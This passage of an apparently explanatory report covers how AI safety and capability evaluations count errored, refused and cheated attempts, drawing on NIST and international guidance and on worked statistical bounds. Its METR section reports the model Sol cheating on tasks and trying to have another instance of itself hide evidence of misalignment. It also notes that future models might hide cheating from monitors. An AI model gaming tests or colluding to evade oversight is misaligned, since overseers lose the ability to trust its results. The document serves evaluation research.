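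METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. According to METR, both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

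METR also treated the cheating as evidence about the model's character. It found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI's monitoring had caught the behaviour and would probably catch something worse. METR would worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by Sol to have another instance of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

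The standard rule scores a run as a failure if cheating is detected, but undetected cheating can still earn a success. A later model that hid its cheating better could therefore get a longer time horizon and have fewer recorded cases of cheating.

### A scoring bug in HCAST

METR had earlier found a simpler fault in HCAST, the collection that supplies many of its longer tasks. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a 2025 post by METR, report that a scoring bug there led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's "performance", which could mean its success rate or its time horizon.

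If the horizon was the figure affected, a true value of 120 minutes would have come out as about 101. A confidence interval wouldn't have exposed an error of that size. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) puts its error bars at a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. Moving Sonnet 4.5 from METR's old harness to Inspect, with the same tasks, raised its estimate from 122 to 164 minutes, which was still within the interval.

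METR corrected scoring faults when it revised the suite in January 2026. It updated 53 tasks and removed 15, and says these generally had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had errors in their scoring code. The announcement doesn't mention the Sonnet 4.5 bug, so it isn't clear whether METR fixed it in this revision or earlier.

A scoring bug is easier to correct than cheating because evaluators can regrade the stored work, whereas an attempt in which the agent copied the answer contains no honest solution to regrade.

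### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, published on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites another news report for the claim that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a working week. This claim is third-hand and doesn't provide a new figure for Sol.

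Adding more long tasks should reduce the effect of each label, as it did in the invented example. The open-ended tasks are also scored differently. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the designs and found none useful. An agent can't pass a task like that by extracting an answer key, though it might learn to write proposals that impress the judges. Human ratings are also slower to collect and harder to reproduce than an automatic pass or fail.

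## What guidance and published safety reports say about failed attempts

METR published Sol's time horizon under three counting rules, so readers could see how much the result depended on the choice of rule. Official guidance on AI evaluations is less demanding. The main documents are draft practices from the US government, a best-practice document from an international network of institutes, and the EU's code of practice for AI companies. For attempts that crash, time out or end in a refusal, they mostly recommend keeping the logs and investigating, so evaluators still have to decide how to count those attempts.

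### The US draft, NIST AI 800-2

NIST is the US agency for measurement and standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released a first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft sets out voluntary practices, mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

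The international document, published in July, still cites the January draft. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (24 November 2026), the renamed centre asks for comments on a separate draft about uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they already know.

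Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to the January draft practice by practice and describes ways to track results, debug evaluations, share data and qualify claims. The closest to a rule on failed attempts is the advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Readers could use item-level results to recalculate a score under another rule, but only if the results include every attempt that never received a verdict. None of the practices the comment cites specifies whether an errored attempt counts as a failure.

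The draft recognises that faults in a test can bias its score. In a passage the researchers quote, NIST warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the task environment, which "may introduce random or systematic variations". This fits Singapore's GSM8K score, whose error margin did not reflect the parsing fault.

Researchers at Princeton University want evaluators to cause some failures deliberately, by injecting interface errors and timeouts to see how an agent copes. In their own tests, agents often handled such faults well but had trouble with reworded instructions. A timeout the evaluator planned is part of the test, but one caused by an overloaded server is still a fault. Evaluators have to record the difference in the log, because the two may look identical to the agent.

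Token limits raise a similar question, because readers can't tell from a published budget how many attempts ran out of tokens. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language news article about the draft, describes evaluation protocols with fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent's input and output. These budgets are meant to stop a model from beating its competitors by using unlimited computing power.

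### The International Network's advice to rerun and record

*Best Practice* comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the 2024 GSM8K comparison under an earlier name. The network's ten members include the US, the UK, Singapore and the EU. The document builds on NIST's draft. Its intended readers are outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page for it, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

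Under the guidance, evaluators should keep full logs of the model's work and separate logs of the grader's judgements, along with the model version, provider, code version and settings. They should read transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs", and sort the failures into categories. If they find a problem, they should write it down, decide whether to rerun the "affected portions" of the test, and keep a record of any fixes.

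This advice covers what to do about a fault but not how to score an attempt that the fault has spoiled. An evaluator who doesn't rerun the attempt could count it as a failure or drop it and still follow the document. The Network also asks evaluators to report confidence intervals and document how they combine repeated attempts, but it doesn't ask them to report how many attempts have no verdict.

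Rerunning only the affected attempts that failed can bias the score upward. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts, and a slow server affected 20 of them, 10 passes and 10 failures. The agent passes half its attempts with or without the slow server. If the evaluator reads only the failed transcripts, notices the server problem and reruns those 10 attempts, about five will pass and the score will rise to about 55%. Rerunning all 20 would leave the expected score at 50%. Evaluators who read failures first can easily make this mistake, so "affected portions" has to include the attempts that passed.

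The Network says that an evaluator trying to measure the upper limit of a model's ability may need to adjust the prompts to reduce refusals, and should document each change. It adds in a footnote that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals, and recommends log analysis. It also recommends tuning prompts on different items from those used for the final score. As a starting point, it suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the items for the final set, or 40 to 60 of a 200-item benchmark. If six verdicts are missing from a set of 40, the lowest and highest possible scores differ by 15 percentage points.

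Many of the cases described so far fall outside the document's scope. It deals mostly with capability tests and excludes red-teaming, automated refusal tests, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes agent evaluations, although many of its practices apply to them, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

### Validity in the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finalised in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security. According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Internal validity generally means the result reflects what was tested rather than a flaw in the method, and external validity means it holds outside the test. Reproducibility means someone else can repeat the work and get a consistent result.

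A 0% attack success rate caused by an expired access key would clearly fail the first requirement. The requirements are less helpful when only some results are lost. In the earlier example with 40 missing verdicts, one company could report 5% and another 25%. If both documented their rules, other teams could reproduce both figures. The summary doesn't include a rule for choosing between them.

| Guidance | Status | What it covers on records | Rule for scoring an errored attempt |
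|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary US draft, January 2026 | Tracking, debugging, item-level results | None among the practices Princeton's researchers cite |
| International Network's best practice | Published July 2026 | Task and grader logs, transcript review, reruns | None |
| EU code, Appendix 3 | Final version, July 2025 | Reproducibility | None in the Network's summary |

There is a reasonable case for leaving the rule open, because a format error can matter in one test and not in another, so a single rule would sometimes be wrong. Evaluators who choose their own rule could still have to state it and publish the counts.

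### Opposite rules in published benchmarks

Some benchmark developers state how they score failed attempts, and their rules conflict. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect. This scores every model on the same number of questions and stops a model from raising its score by declining hard ones. The rule also penalises some sensible behaviour. When the researchers removed the images from questions, GPT-5 models sometimes left the answer blank and explained that the figure was missing, and those replies scored zero in the main results. A separate analysis examined what happened when the models had to guess.

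*Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, treats faults and refusals differently. If a model returns nothing or a temporary error occurs, the harness retries up to twice, raises the reply limit from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and logs any recovery. The benchmark counts refusals as failures and also reports them separately. The policy is one sentence long, so it is easy to publish beside a score, but it doesn't cover a failure that persists through both retries. A model cut off partway through an answer at 2,048 tokens also wouldn't qualify for a retry under the stated rule, so it wouldn't get the larger limit.

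*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) excludes refusals in some of its tests, as well as grading errors, and logs a reason for each exclusion. It also leaves out multiple-choice questions the model first answered incorrectly, because the tests measure how consistent a model is on questions it got right. This is sensible for that purpose, but it means each model is tested on its own set of questions.

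For example, a model asked 100 questions might answer 70 correctly and 15 incorrectly, refuse 10, and fail to answer five because the connection dropped. The second row assumes that the model answers four of those five correctly on the retry.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals and lost attempts as wrong | 70 / 100 | 70% |
| Retry lost attempts and count refusals as wrong | 74 / 100 | 74% |
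| Exclude refusals and lost attempts | 70 / 85 | 82% |

Evaluations also need a stated rule for cases where the grader doesn't return a grade. In *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how graders react to rewording, one grader declined to judge a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. If a harness recorded these refusals as unreadable output, a developer might think the grader had trouble with the format and waste time trying to fix that. *JudgeSense* also notes that rewording the instructions can change whether a grader answers at all. Comparing two wordings only on the graded items can therefore be misleading, since the grader may have declined different items under each wording.

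### Transcript review in seven steps

If the counting rule depends on why an attempt failed, someone has to find out why. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this, drawing on practices from UK AISI, the US centre CAISI, METR, Princeton and others. CAISI says in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* that it contributed lessons to the guide from its own research on agents that cheat.

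The analyst starts with a question, such as whether the evaluation worked as intended, then gathers the logs into a database, reads some of them, and makes the question measurable. "Why did the agent fail?" might become "Are task failures due to missing tools?", which the analyst can check by searching the logs for "command not found". The analyst then builds and validates scanners and analyses the results statistically. Scanners can be simple text searches or model-based, like those of Mohl and colleagues.

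Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing transcripts with a purpose as well as at random. Useful places to look include:

- attempts that ended in a tool error or hit a token limit;
- items on which the same model sometimes passed and sometimes failed;
- successes that took suspiciously few steps, which may indicate a shortcut;
- models that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

Two of these lead the analyst to successes, which helps to prevent the one-sided reruns described above.

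The guide's running example is a hacking test in which agents attempted 40 Cybench challenges ten times each. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some agents had called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. To measure how common this was, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search missed refusals worded differently, which can also happen with garak's keyword list. Models from different generations also phrased their refusals differently, so a fixed list of words could make one model appear to refuse less than another.

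Preparing the database can remove failed attempts. In the example, Dubois and colleagues filter out empty and incomplete runs before they begin reading. They are left with 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 challenges, but don't say in that passage how many they removed. The total isn't divisible by four, so the models can't all have the same number of transcripts. The filter makes sense for a study of refusals, since an empty log contains nothing to read, but the incomplete runs may be the most useful part for an analyst who wants to know what went wrong with the evaluation. According to the guide, whether to exclude logs, fill in missing values or use incomplete data depends on "the analysis goals".

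An error can also change the model's behaviour without ending the attempt. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, whose error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This could reveal to a model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed the problem only later. An attempt with this kind of error would finish normally and receive a verdict, so it wouldn't appear in any count of errors.

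### Recording causes and reviewing at scale

Reading a transcript doesn't always show why an attempt failed. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) proposes a four-field record that separates the visible failure from its explanation. The table applies this record to an invented attempt in which an agent's web search returns an error and the agent gives up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
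| What was visible | Tool error |
| Where it happened | Tool interface |
| Cause | Possibly a broken search service |
| Strength of the evidence | Underdetermined |

The last field can also be "demonstrated", "strongly supported" or "consistent with". Filling in these fields takes more work than choosing one error code, but it avoids recording a guess as a fact. An evaluator could exclude only the attempts with a demonstrated fault in the test, then show how the score would change if the uncertain ones were excluded too.

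CAISI uses language models to review transcripts of agent tests because occasional spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. Each model receives the transcript, the original score and information about the intended solution. It reports any problem with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the relevant message numbers. CAISI combines the scores from several reviewers, and its published results include detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

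Averaging reviewers' confidence scores can hide disagreement. If three reviewers give a problem scores of 8, 4 and 2, the average of 4.7 falls below the threshold, even though one reviewer was fairly sure. A lower threshold would catch the problem but would also produce more false alarms. Published results should therefore include the threshold. CAISI encourages evaluators to share information about their review methods when they report agent evaluations.

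### What Evaluation Cards found missing

Published results often lack even more basic details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks (the introduction gives the total as 101,955). Its system combines information about the benchmark, the model and the run into one record, then flags missing details and disagreements.

At least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. These details include the prompt template, the reasoning setting and the maximum length of a reply. For the typical benchmark, the available documentation filled only 10.7% of the fields. Developers did worst on reproducibility. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported results, the developers' reports filled 0.0% of the relevant fields, compared with 16.6%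 for the outside reports.

These figures describe what reached the database. A developer may have published a setting in a long PDF that the software didn't collect, so a blank field doesn't prove that the developer kept it secret. A reader comparing models would still have to find the setting elsewhere.

For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. This makes faults in a test difficult to notice. Singapore's institute, for example, corrected its GSM8K score only after comparing it with two others. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than Reuel and colleagues' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Lost attempts could explain some of these differences, but so could different prompts or tools.

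The cards' outline has headings for run logs, changes made during a run and differences between runs, but none specifically for errors, refusals or excluded attempts. The underlying data format can store individual results as well as totals, and it accepts logs converted from Inspect. An analyst could count the failed attempts, but only if the evaluator had uploaded the individual records and the conversion had kept the errors. Reuel and colleagues leave some decisions, such as fixes made partway through a run, to linked records outside the card.

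A full set of reproducibility fields therefore wouldn't guarantee that a safety score included every planned attempt.

### Scores "with fallback" and other combined systems

Readers also need to know which system produced a score. OpenAI notes in its advice on third-party evaluations that a harness that retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes in a simpler harness. It asks evaluators who make a claim about the most a system can do to report the harness, the tools, the budget and why they chose that setup. The Network also wants evaluators to document the provider and whether safeguards were on.

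The label "with fallback" raises the same issue. Anthropic's server can pass a request to another model if the first Claude model refuses it, so the score describes the combination of models. Suppose the first model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 56 right and refuses the other 20. If the fallback model gets eight of those 20 right, the combined score is 64%.

| What the score covers | Calculation | Score |
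|---|---|---|
| Both models, with fallback | 64 / 100 | 64% |
| First model, with refusals as failures | 56 / 100 | 56% |
| First model, only the questions it answered | 56 / 80 | 70% |

The 64% is the most useful figure for a customer who will have the fallback turned on. It doesn't measure the first model's knowledge, because the fallback model supplied an eighth of the correct answers. On harmful prompts, the service could also be less safe than the first model alone if the fallback model complied with a request the first had refused. A report using the label should name the fallback model and give the number of replies it supplied.

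### The case against heavier disclosure

Evaluators have some good reasons to resist longer reports, including the work they require. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work teams have already done for other documents, and have historically not caught on. The Network acknowledges that outside evaluators may not have the resources to follow all of its advice, but does not say which practices they should prioritize.

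Some disclosures take much more work than others. Reading hundreds of transcripts may take days, but a harness such as Inspect already records errors and unscored results, and a script can count them. Reuel and colleagues address the burden by automatically extracting information from existing records. Their cards also remain usable when some fields are empty, which reduces the work of taking part but makes it easy to leave out an embarrassing number.

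Test security is a stronger objection. If questions become public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, and later scores will mean less. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's policy head, told FedScoop that the company kept the data for DualChem, its 600-question chemistry benchmark, private for this reason. Transcripts can also reveal the questions, and those from a hacking test might contain a working attack. A list of the prompts that a filter missed would help someone trying to get past it.

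An evaluator can still publish totals, such as "Of 600 questions, 25 ended in errors and 40 in refusals," without giving away any of the chemistry. The evaluator could also publish results under meaningless item numbers and let a few trusted reviewers read the transcripts. *Mizan* offers a way to protect the published record as well. Each run has a digital fingerprint that anyone can use to check that the score hasn't changed, though not that it was correct. Certificates that the benchmark has revoked stay visible.

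Some readers may also find a short report more useful than a long one. A minister deciding whether to act on a safety result is unlikely to read a table of parser errors. Reuel and colleagues deal with this by displaying the same record differently for researchers and policymakers. A policymaker's version could leave the causes of failed attempts to a separate page, as long as it showed coverage wherever it showed the score.

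The hardest objection to answer is that an evaluator who reports that 20% of attempts failed may look less competent than one who had the same problems and reported only a percentage score. When guidance is voluntary, this disadvantage falls only on the most open organisations. A common requirement to report planned attempts, verdicts, errors and refusals would spread it more evenly. Everyone would have to use the same definitions, though, because error counts are difficult to compare when one tool labels a blocked reply a refusal and another labels it an error.

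## Calculating a safety rate when verdicts are missing

If an evaluator publishes the number of planned attempts, harmful verdicts and missing verdicts, readers can work out how much the missing verdicts could change the safety rate, even if nobody knows why they are missing.

### The lowest and highest possible rates

Let n be the number of planned attempts, h the number of harmful verdicts and m the number of missing verdicts. If x of the missing attempts would have received a harmful verdict, the rate in the planned set is (h + x)/n. Nobody knows x, but it can't be less than 0 or more than m, so the rate must lie between

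h/n and (h + m)/n.

In the earlier example of 200 prompts, with 10 harmful verdicts and 40 missing, the range is 5% to 25%.

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them by splitting the overall rate into a part that researchers can observe and a part they can't:

overall rate = (rate among scored attempts × share scored) + (rate among missing attempts × share missing).

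For the 200 prompts, this is 6.25% × 0.8 + q × 0.2, or 5% + 0.2q, where q is the unknown rate among the missing attempts. The result ranges from 5% if q is 0% to 25% if q is 100%, a difference of 20 percentage points, which equals the share of missing verdicts.

An evaluator who knows something about the missing attempts can put a limit on q. If q is at most 50%, for example, the overall rate can't exceed 15%. Stronger assumptions make a conclusion more precise but less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

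Some statisticians have found worst-case bounds unhelpful. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested a similarly cautious treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954, but Cochran later decided that the possible errors it allowed for were too large to be useful. Jiang and Ding (2018), in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification*, also call worst-case bounds "often too wide to be informative". A range of 5% to 25% doesn't show whether a model stays under a 10% limit. But the range is wide because 40 verdicts are missing, and they would still be missing if the report gave 6.25% instead.

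The range for the difference between two models is even wider, because their shares of missing verdicts add together. If a second model has 12 harmful verdicts and 40 missing on the same 200 prompts, its range is 6% to 26%. The first model's rate could be anywhere from 21 points lower than the second's to 19 points higher.

The method also works for partial credit if scores run from 0 to 1. The evaluator calculates the average with every missing score set to 0, then again with every missing score set to 1. METR similarly calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon twice, counting cheating first as failure and then as success.

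### Why a confidence interval doesn't cover missing verdicts

Suppose the 160 scored attempts had included no harmful answers. If each attempt has an independent chance p of a harmful answer, the chance of seeing none in 160 is (1 − p)¹⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the limit is roughly 3/160, or 1.9%. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

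Reporting only "0%, with an upper limit of 1.9%" would be misleading, because the 40 missing attempts make up 20% of the planned set and all of them could have been harmful. The 1.9% limit accounts for chance variation among attempts like the 160 that received verdicts, but not for the possibility that the other 40 were different.

Running a larger test doesn't solve the problem if the same share of attempts goes missing.

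| Planned | Scored, none harmful | Missing | Upper limit by the rule of three | Highest possible rate in the planned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 1.9% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.19% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 0.019% | 20% |

Economists distinguish statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which do not. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains that missing data cause an identification problem because a larger sample will have missing data too.

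The two calculations can also describe different sets of prompts. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces a February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The range from h/n to (h + m)/n covers only the planned attempts. An evaluator making a claim about similar prompts has to allow for both missing verdicts and chance. A cautious evaluator can count all 40 missing attempts as harmful and calculate an upper confidence limit for 40 out of 200, which is about 25%.

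### When dropping missing attempts is harmless

Dropping the missing attempts gives a rate of h/(n − m). Its error follows from the split in Manski's derivation:

reported rate − true rate = share missing × (rate among scored attempts − rate among missing attempts).

The error is small if few attempts are missing or if the missing attempts resemble the others. If half of the 40 missing replies were harmful, the error would be 0.2 × (6.25 − 50), or −8.75 percentage points.

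Manski defines data as "missing at random" when the reasons they are missing are statistically independent of the outcomes. Social scientists often assume this, but he considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, where chance decides which outcomes researchers see. Evaluators can create something similar by shuffling their prompts, so that a ten-minute outage of the provider's servers affects a random selection of them. Shuffling doesn't help when the reply causes the failure, as when a reply containing long instructions exceeds a time limit.

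A weaker assumption is that missing attempts resemble scored attempts on the same topic. Suppose half of the 200 prompts are about chemistry and half about fraud.

| Topic | Planned | Scored | Harmful | Rate among scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 100 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Fraud | 100 | 96 | 2 | 2.1% |

Most of the missing attempts are on chemistry, where the model gives more harmful answers. Weighting both topics equally, as in the plan, raises the estimate from 6.25% to 7.3%. This estimate is still too low if the missing chemistry answers were the model's worst.

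Sorting the missing attempts by cause can narrow the range without any such assumption. Jiang and Ding tighten their bounds by using information about types of missing data, which evaluation logs often contain. Suppose 25 of the 40 attempts lost their connection before the prompt reached the model, and the other 15 finished but the grader returned nothing usable. If a person reads those 15 replies and finds six harmful, there are 16 harmful verdicts and 25 missing ones, and the range shrinks to between 8% and 20.5%.

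Manski also describes narrowing a range by comparing groups that should have the same underlying rate. An evaluator could split the prompts at random between two companies that host the same open model. If the range is 5% to 25% at one company and 12% to 40% at the other, a shared rate must lie between 12% and 25%. This works only if the model behaves the same way at both companies, and even then, small groups can differ by chance.

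### How wrong would the assumption have to be?

An evaluator who does drop the missing attempts can calculate how different they would have to be to change the conclusion. Clinical statisticians call this a tipping-point analysis. If the limit for a pass is T, the conclusion changes when the rate among missing attempts exceeds

(T × n − h)/m.

With a limit of 10% for the 200 prompts, this is (20 − 10)/40, or 25%. The model stays within the limit unless the missing replies were harmful at least four times as often as the scored ones. That probably isn't plausible if the replies are missing because of random connection errors, but it easily could be if a grader refused to read them.

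Other checks are less demanding than they look. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, excludes refusals and unreadable answers, counts them, and then repeats the analysis with each gap filled by the most common answer to that item. This is reasonable for a survey of values, but in a harmful-response test the most common outcome is usually safe, so filling the gaps this way would mostly amount to counting missing attempts as safe.

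### How retries can bias a score

Retrying a failed attempt seems better than dropping it, because the retry may produce a verdict. But retries can introduce the same bias. Take an agent that succeeds on 40% of its attempts, fails on 40% and crashes on 20%, and suppose that every crashed attempt would otherwise have failed. Its true success rate is 40%. If the evaluator drops the crashes, the reported rate is 40/80, or 50%. If the harness retries every crash until it gets a verdict, and each retry has the same chances as the original attempt, the rate is

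0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2² × 0.4 + … = 0.4/(1 − 0.2) = 50%.

Even a single retry raises the rate to 48%, with 4% of attempts still lacking a verdict. The agent gets another chance when an attempt that was going to fail crashes, but not when it fails without crashing. Anthropic found a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench, where most attempts that crashed under tight memory limits would have failed anyway.

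Retries can also make a model look safer. Suppose a model would give a harmful answer to 20% of prompts, and half of those answers are so long that they time out. On the first try, 10% of attempts end in a harmful verdict, 80% in a safe one and 10% in a timeout. Retrying until there is a verdict gives a harmful rate of 10/90, or 11%, which is little more than half the true rate.

UK AISI warns Inspect's users about a related problem. If certain kinds of input trigger a bug, retries give the model more chances at those inputs, which may raise its score on them. UK AISI recommends checking whether retried attempts have significantly different results from the rest. That check would miss the bias in the 40/40/20 example, because the retried attempts end up with a 50% success rate, the same as the attempts that never crashed. To find the bias, someone has to look at what the agent was doing before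 the crashes.

A retry is safest when the fault occurs before the model receives the prompt. Once an agent has started work, resuming from a saved state is better than starting again, because it preserves the agent's mistakes as well as its progress. If resuming isn't possible, the evaluator can publish the range for first tries beside the rate after retries. For the agent that crashes, that range is 40% to 60%, which includes the true rate.

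### Defining the quantity before the run

Whether an interrupted attempt counts as missing depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Clinical researchers face the same problem when patients stop taking a drug, switch to another one or die before the final measurement. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), also called E9(R1), is a guideline on this problem from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates rules for drug testing. Under the guideline, researchers define an *estimand*, a precise description of the quantity they want to estimate, before they choose a calculation. They specify the patients, the treatments, the outcome and how to summarise it.

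They also have to decide how to handle each "intercurrent event", which is something that happens after treatment starts and affects what the measurements mean or whether they exist. ICH distinguishes these events from missing data. A patient who stops taking the drug has had an intercurrent event, but doctors can often still measure the patient's health. If the patient leaves the trial and nobody takes the measurement, the data are missing.

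A refusal in an AI evaluation resembles a patient stopping treatment in a clinical trial, because the log records what happened and the evaluator has to decide what it means. A lost connection or an unreadable grade instead leaves missing data. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Missings Not At Random in the Estimand Framework* (2025) notes that patients who stop treatment can then skip appointments, which also leaves missing data. A refusal might similarly cause missing data by crashing a harness that expects a tool call, so an evaluation plan needs rules for both refusals and missing data.

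ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events. The right-hand column adapts them to refusals.

| Strategy | What it could mean for a refusal |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Let the attempt continue and score the final outcome, whether or not the model refused along the way |
| Composite variable | Count the refusal as an outcome in its own right, such as a failed task |
| Hypothetical | Estimate what the model would have done if it had not refused |
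| While on treatment | Score only what the model did before it refused |
| Principal stratum | Limit the question to items that the model would not refuse |

In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) object that E9(R1) puts the list of events before the question. They also argue that "while on treatment" describes what to do with the data rather than what to estimate, and that nobody can identify the patients in a principal stratum. They propose that researchers first write down the trial that would answer their question, including exactly what each patient should do, so that it is clear which events break the plan. If the plan tells patients to stop the drug after serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason is following the plan, but one who stops because they dislike the doctor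 is not.

The same approach classifies many interrupted attempts. An attempt is complete if the agent uses up the planned token budget, but its verdict is missing if an operator stops the agent early.

Hernán and colleagues also point out that researchers often try to estimate what would have happened if every patient had followed the treatment plan by analysing only the patients who did. Those patients may have been healthier to begin with. An evaluator who drops refusals and presents the result as the model's capability makes the same mistake.

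The term "estimand" already appears in AI research. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines it as a quantity that researchers specify before they collect data. The paper distinguishes the effect of offering people an AI system from the effect on those who use it, since some people who are offered the system never use it.

### One refusal, three questions

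Suppose an evaluator asks an agent 100 times to break into a test server. The agent completes the attack 20 times, tries and fails 50 times, and refuses 30 times. How the evaluator should count a refusal depends on whether the evaluation measures capability (what the model can do), deployed behaviour (what users get from the product) or propensity (what the model tends to do when it has the choice).

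| Question | How a refusal counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: how often could the agent complete the attack? | Missing | 20% to 50% |
| Deployed behaviour: how often does a user get a completed attack? | Not completed | 20% |
| Propensity: how often does the agent attempt the attack? | Declined | 70% |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The 70% is the best guide to the agent's willingness, though it doesn't measure skill.

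Results from a propensity test for secret sabotage should include a separate refusal rate, because an agent that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it. Some agents in UK AISI's studies refused the work.

### A model results table

The table below continues the example of 200 harmful prompts and concerns deployed behaviour. Before the run, the evaluator sets a limit of 10% and a minimum coverage of 95%. After the first pass, a person reads the 15 replies without a grade and finds six harmful answers and nine refusals. The evaluator also reruns the 25 attempts that never reached the model. Of these, one gets a harmful answer, 22 get refusals and two fail again.

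| | First pass | After follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attempts | 200 | 200 |
| Scored | 160 | 198 |
| Harmful (included in scored) | 10 | 17 |
| Refused (included in scored) | 150 | 181 |
| Errored | 25 | 2 |
| Unscored | 15 | 0 |
| Retried | 0 | 25 |
| Coverage | 80% | 99% |
| Headline rate | 10/160 = 6.25% | 17/198 = 8.6% |
| Range | 5% to 25% | 8.5% to 9.5% |
| Rule used | Refusals count as safe; the headline rate excludes missing verdicts | Same |
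| Result | Inconclusive | Pass |

Scored, errored and unscored attempts add up to the planned total, so readers can check that none were left out. Retried attempts need a separate row because they are also counted in one of the others. In a capability test, refusals would count as missing verdicts instead of scored attempts. If each item has several attempts, the evaluator should count the individual attempts, since UK AISI warns that Inspect combines them before producing its summary counts.

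The follow-up raised the reported rate of harmful answers because the replies the grader had failed to grade included an unusually high share of harmful ones. The pass applies only to these 200 prompts. For similar prompts, 17 harmful answers in 198 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 13%, so showing that the wider rate is below 10% would need a larger test.

The evaluator can state under the table when they chose the rule. ICH likewise asks clinical trial researchers to state whether they planned each analysis in advance or added it later. It also asks for the number and timing of intercurrent events in each treatment group. In an AI evaluation, the timing could show whether 25 errors came from one short outage or occurred throughout the run.

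### How much coverage a pass requires

The strictest approach is to declare a pass only if the model would stay within the limit with every missing attempt counted as harmful. That requires (h + m)/n to be no more than T. Since coverage is 1 − m/n, this is the same as

coverage ≥ 1 − T + h/n.

With a limit of 10% and no harmful verdicts, coverage has to be at least 90%. If 5% of the planned attempts have received harmful verdicts, coverage has to be at least 95%. With a limit of 1% and no harmful verdicts, it has to be at least 99%, which allows no more than two missing verdicts in 200 planned attempts.

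Low coverage can prevent a pass, but it can't excuse a failure. If 30 of the 200 prompts draw harmful answers, the rate is at least 15% however the missing attempts would have turned out. An evaluation therefore needs three possible results:

- fail, if h/n is above the limit;
- pass, if (h + m)/n is within the limit and coverage meets the minimum;
- inconclusive in all other cases.

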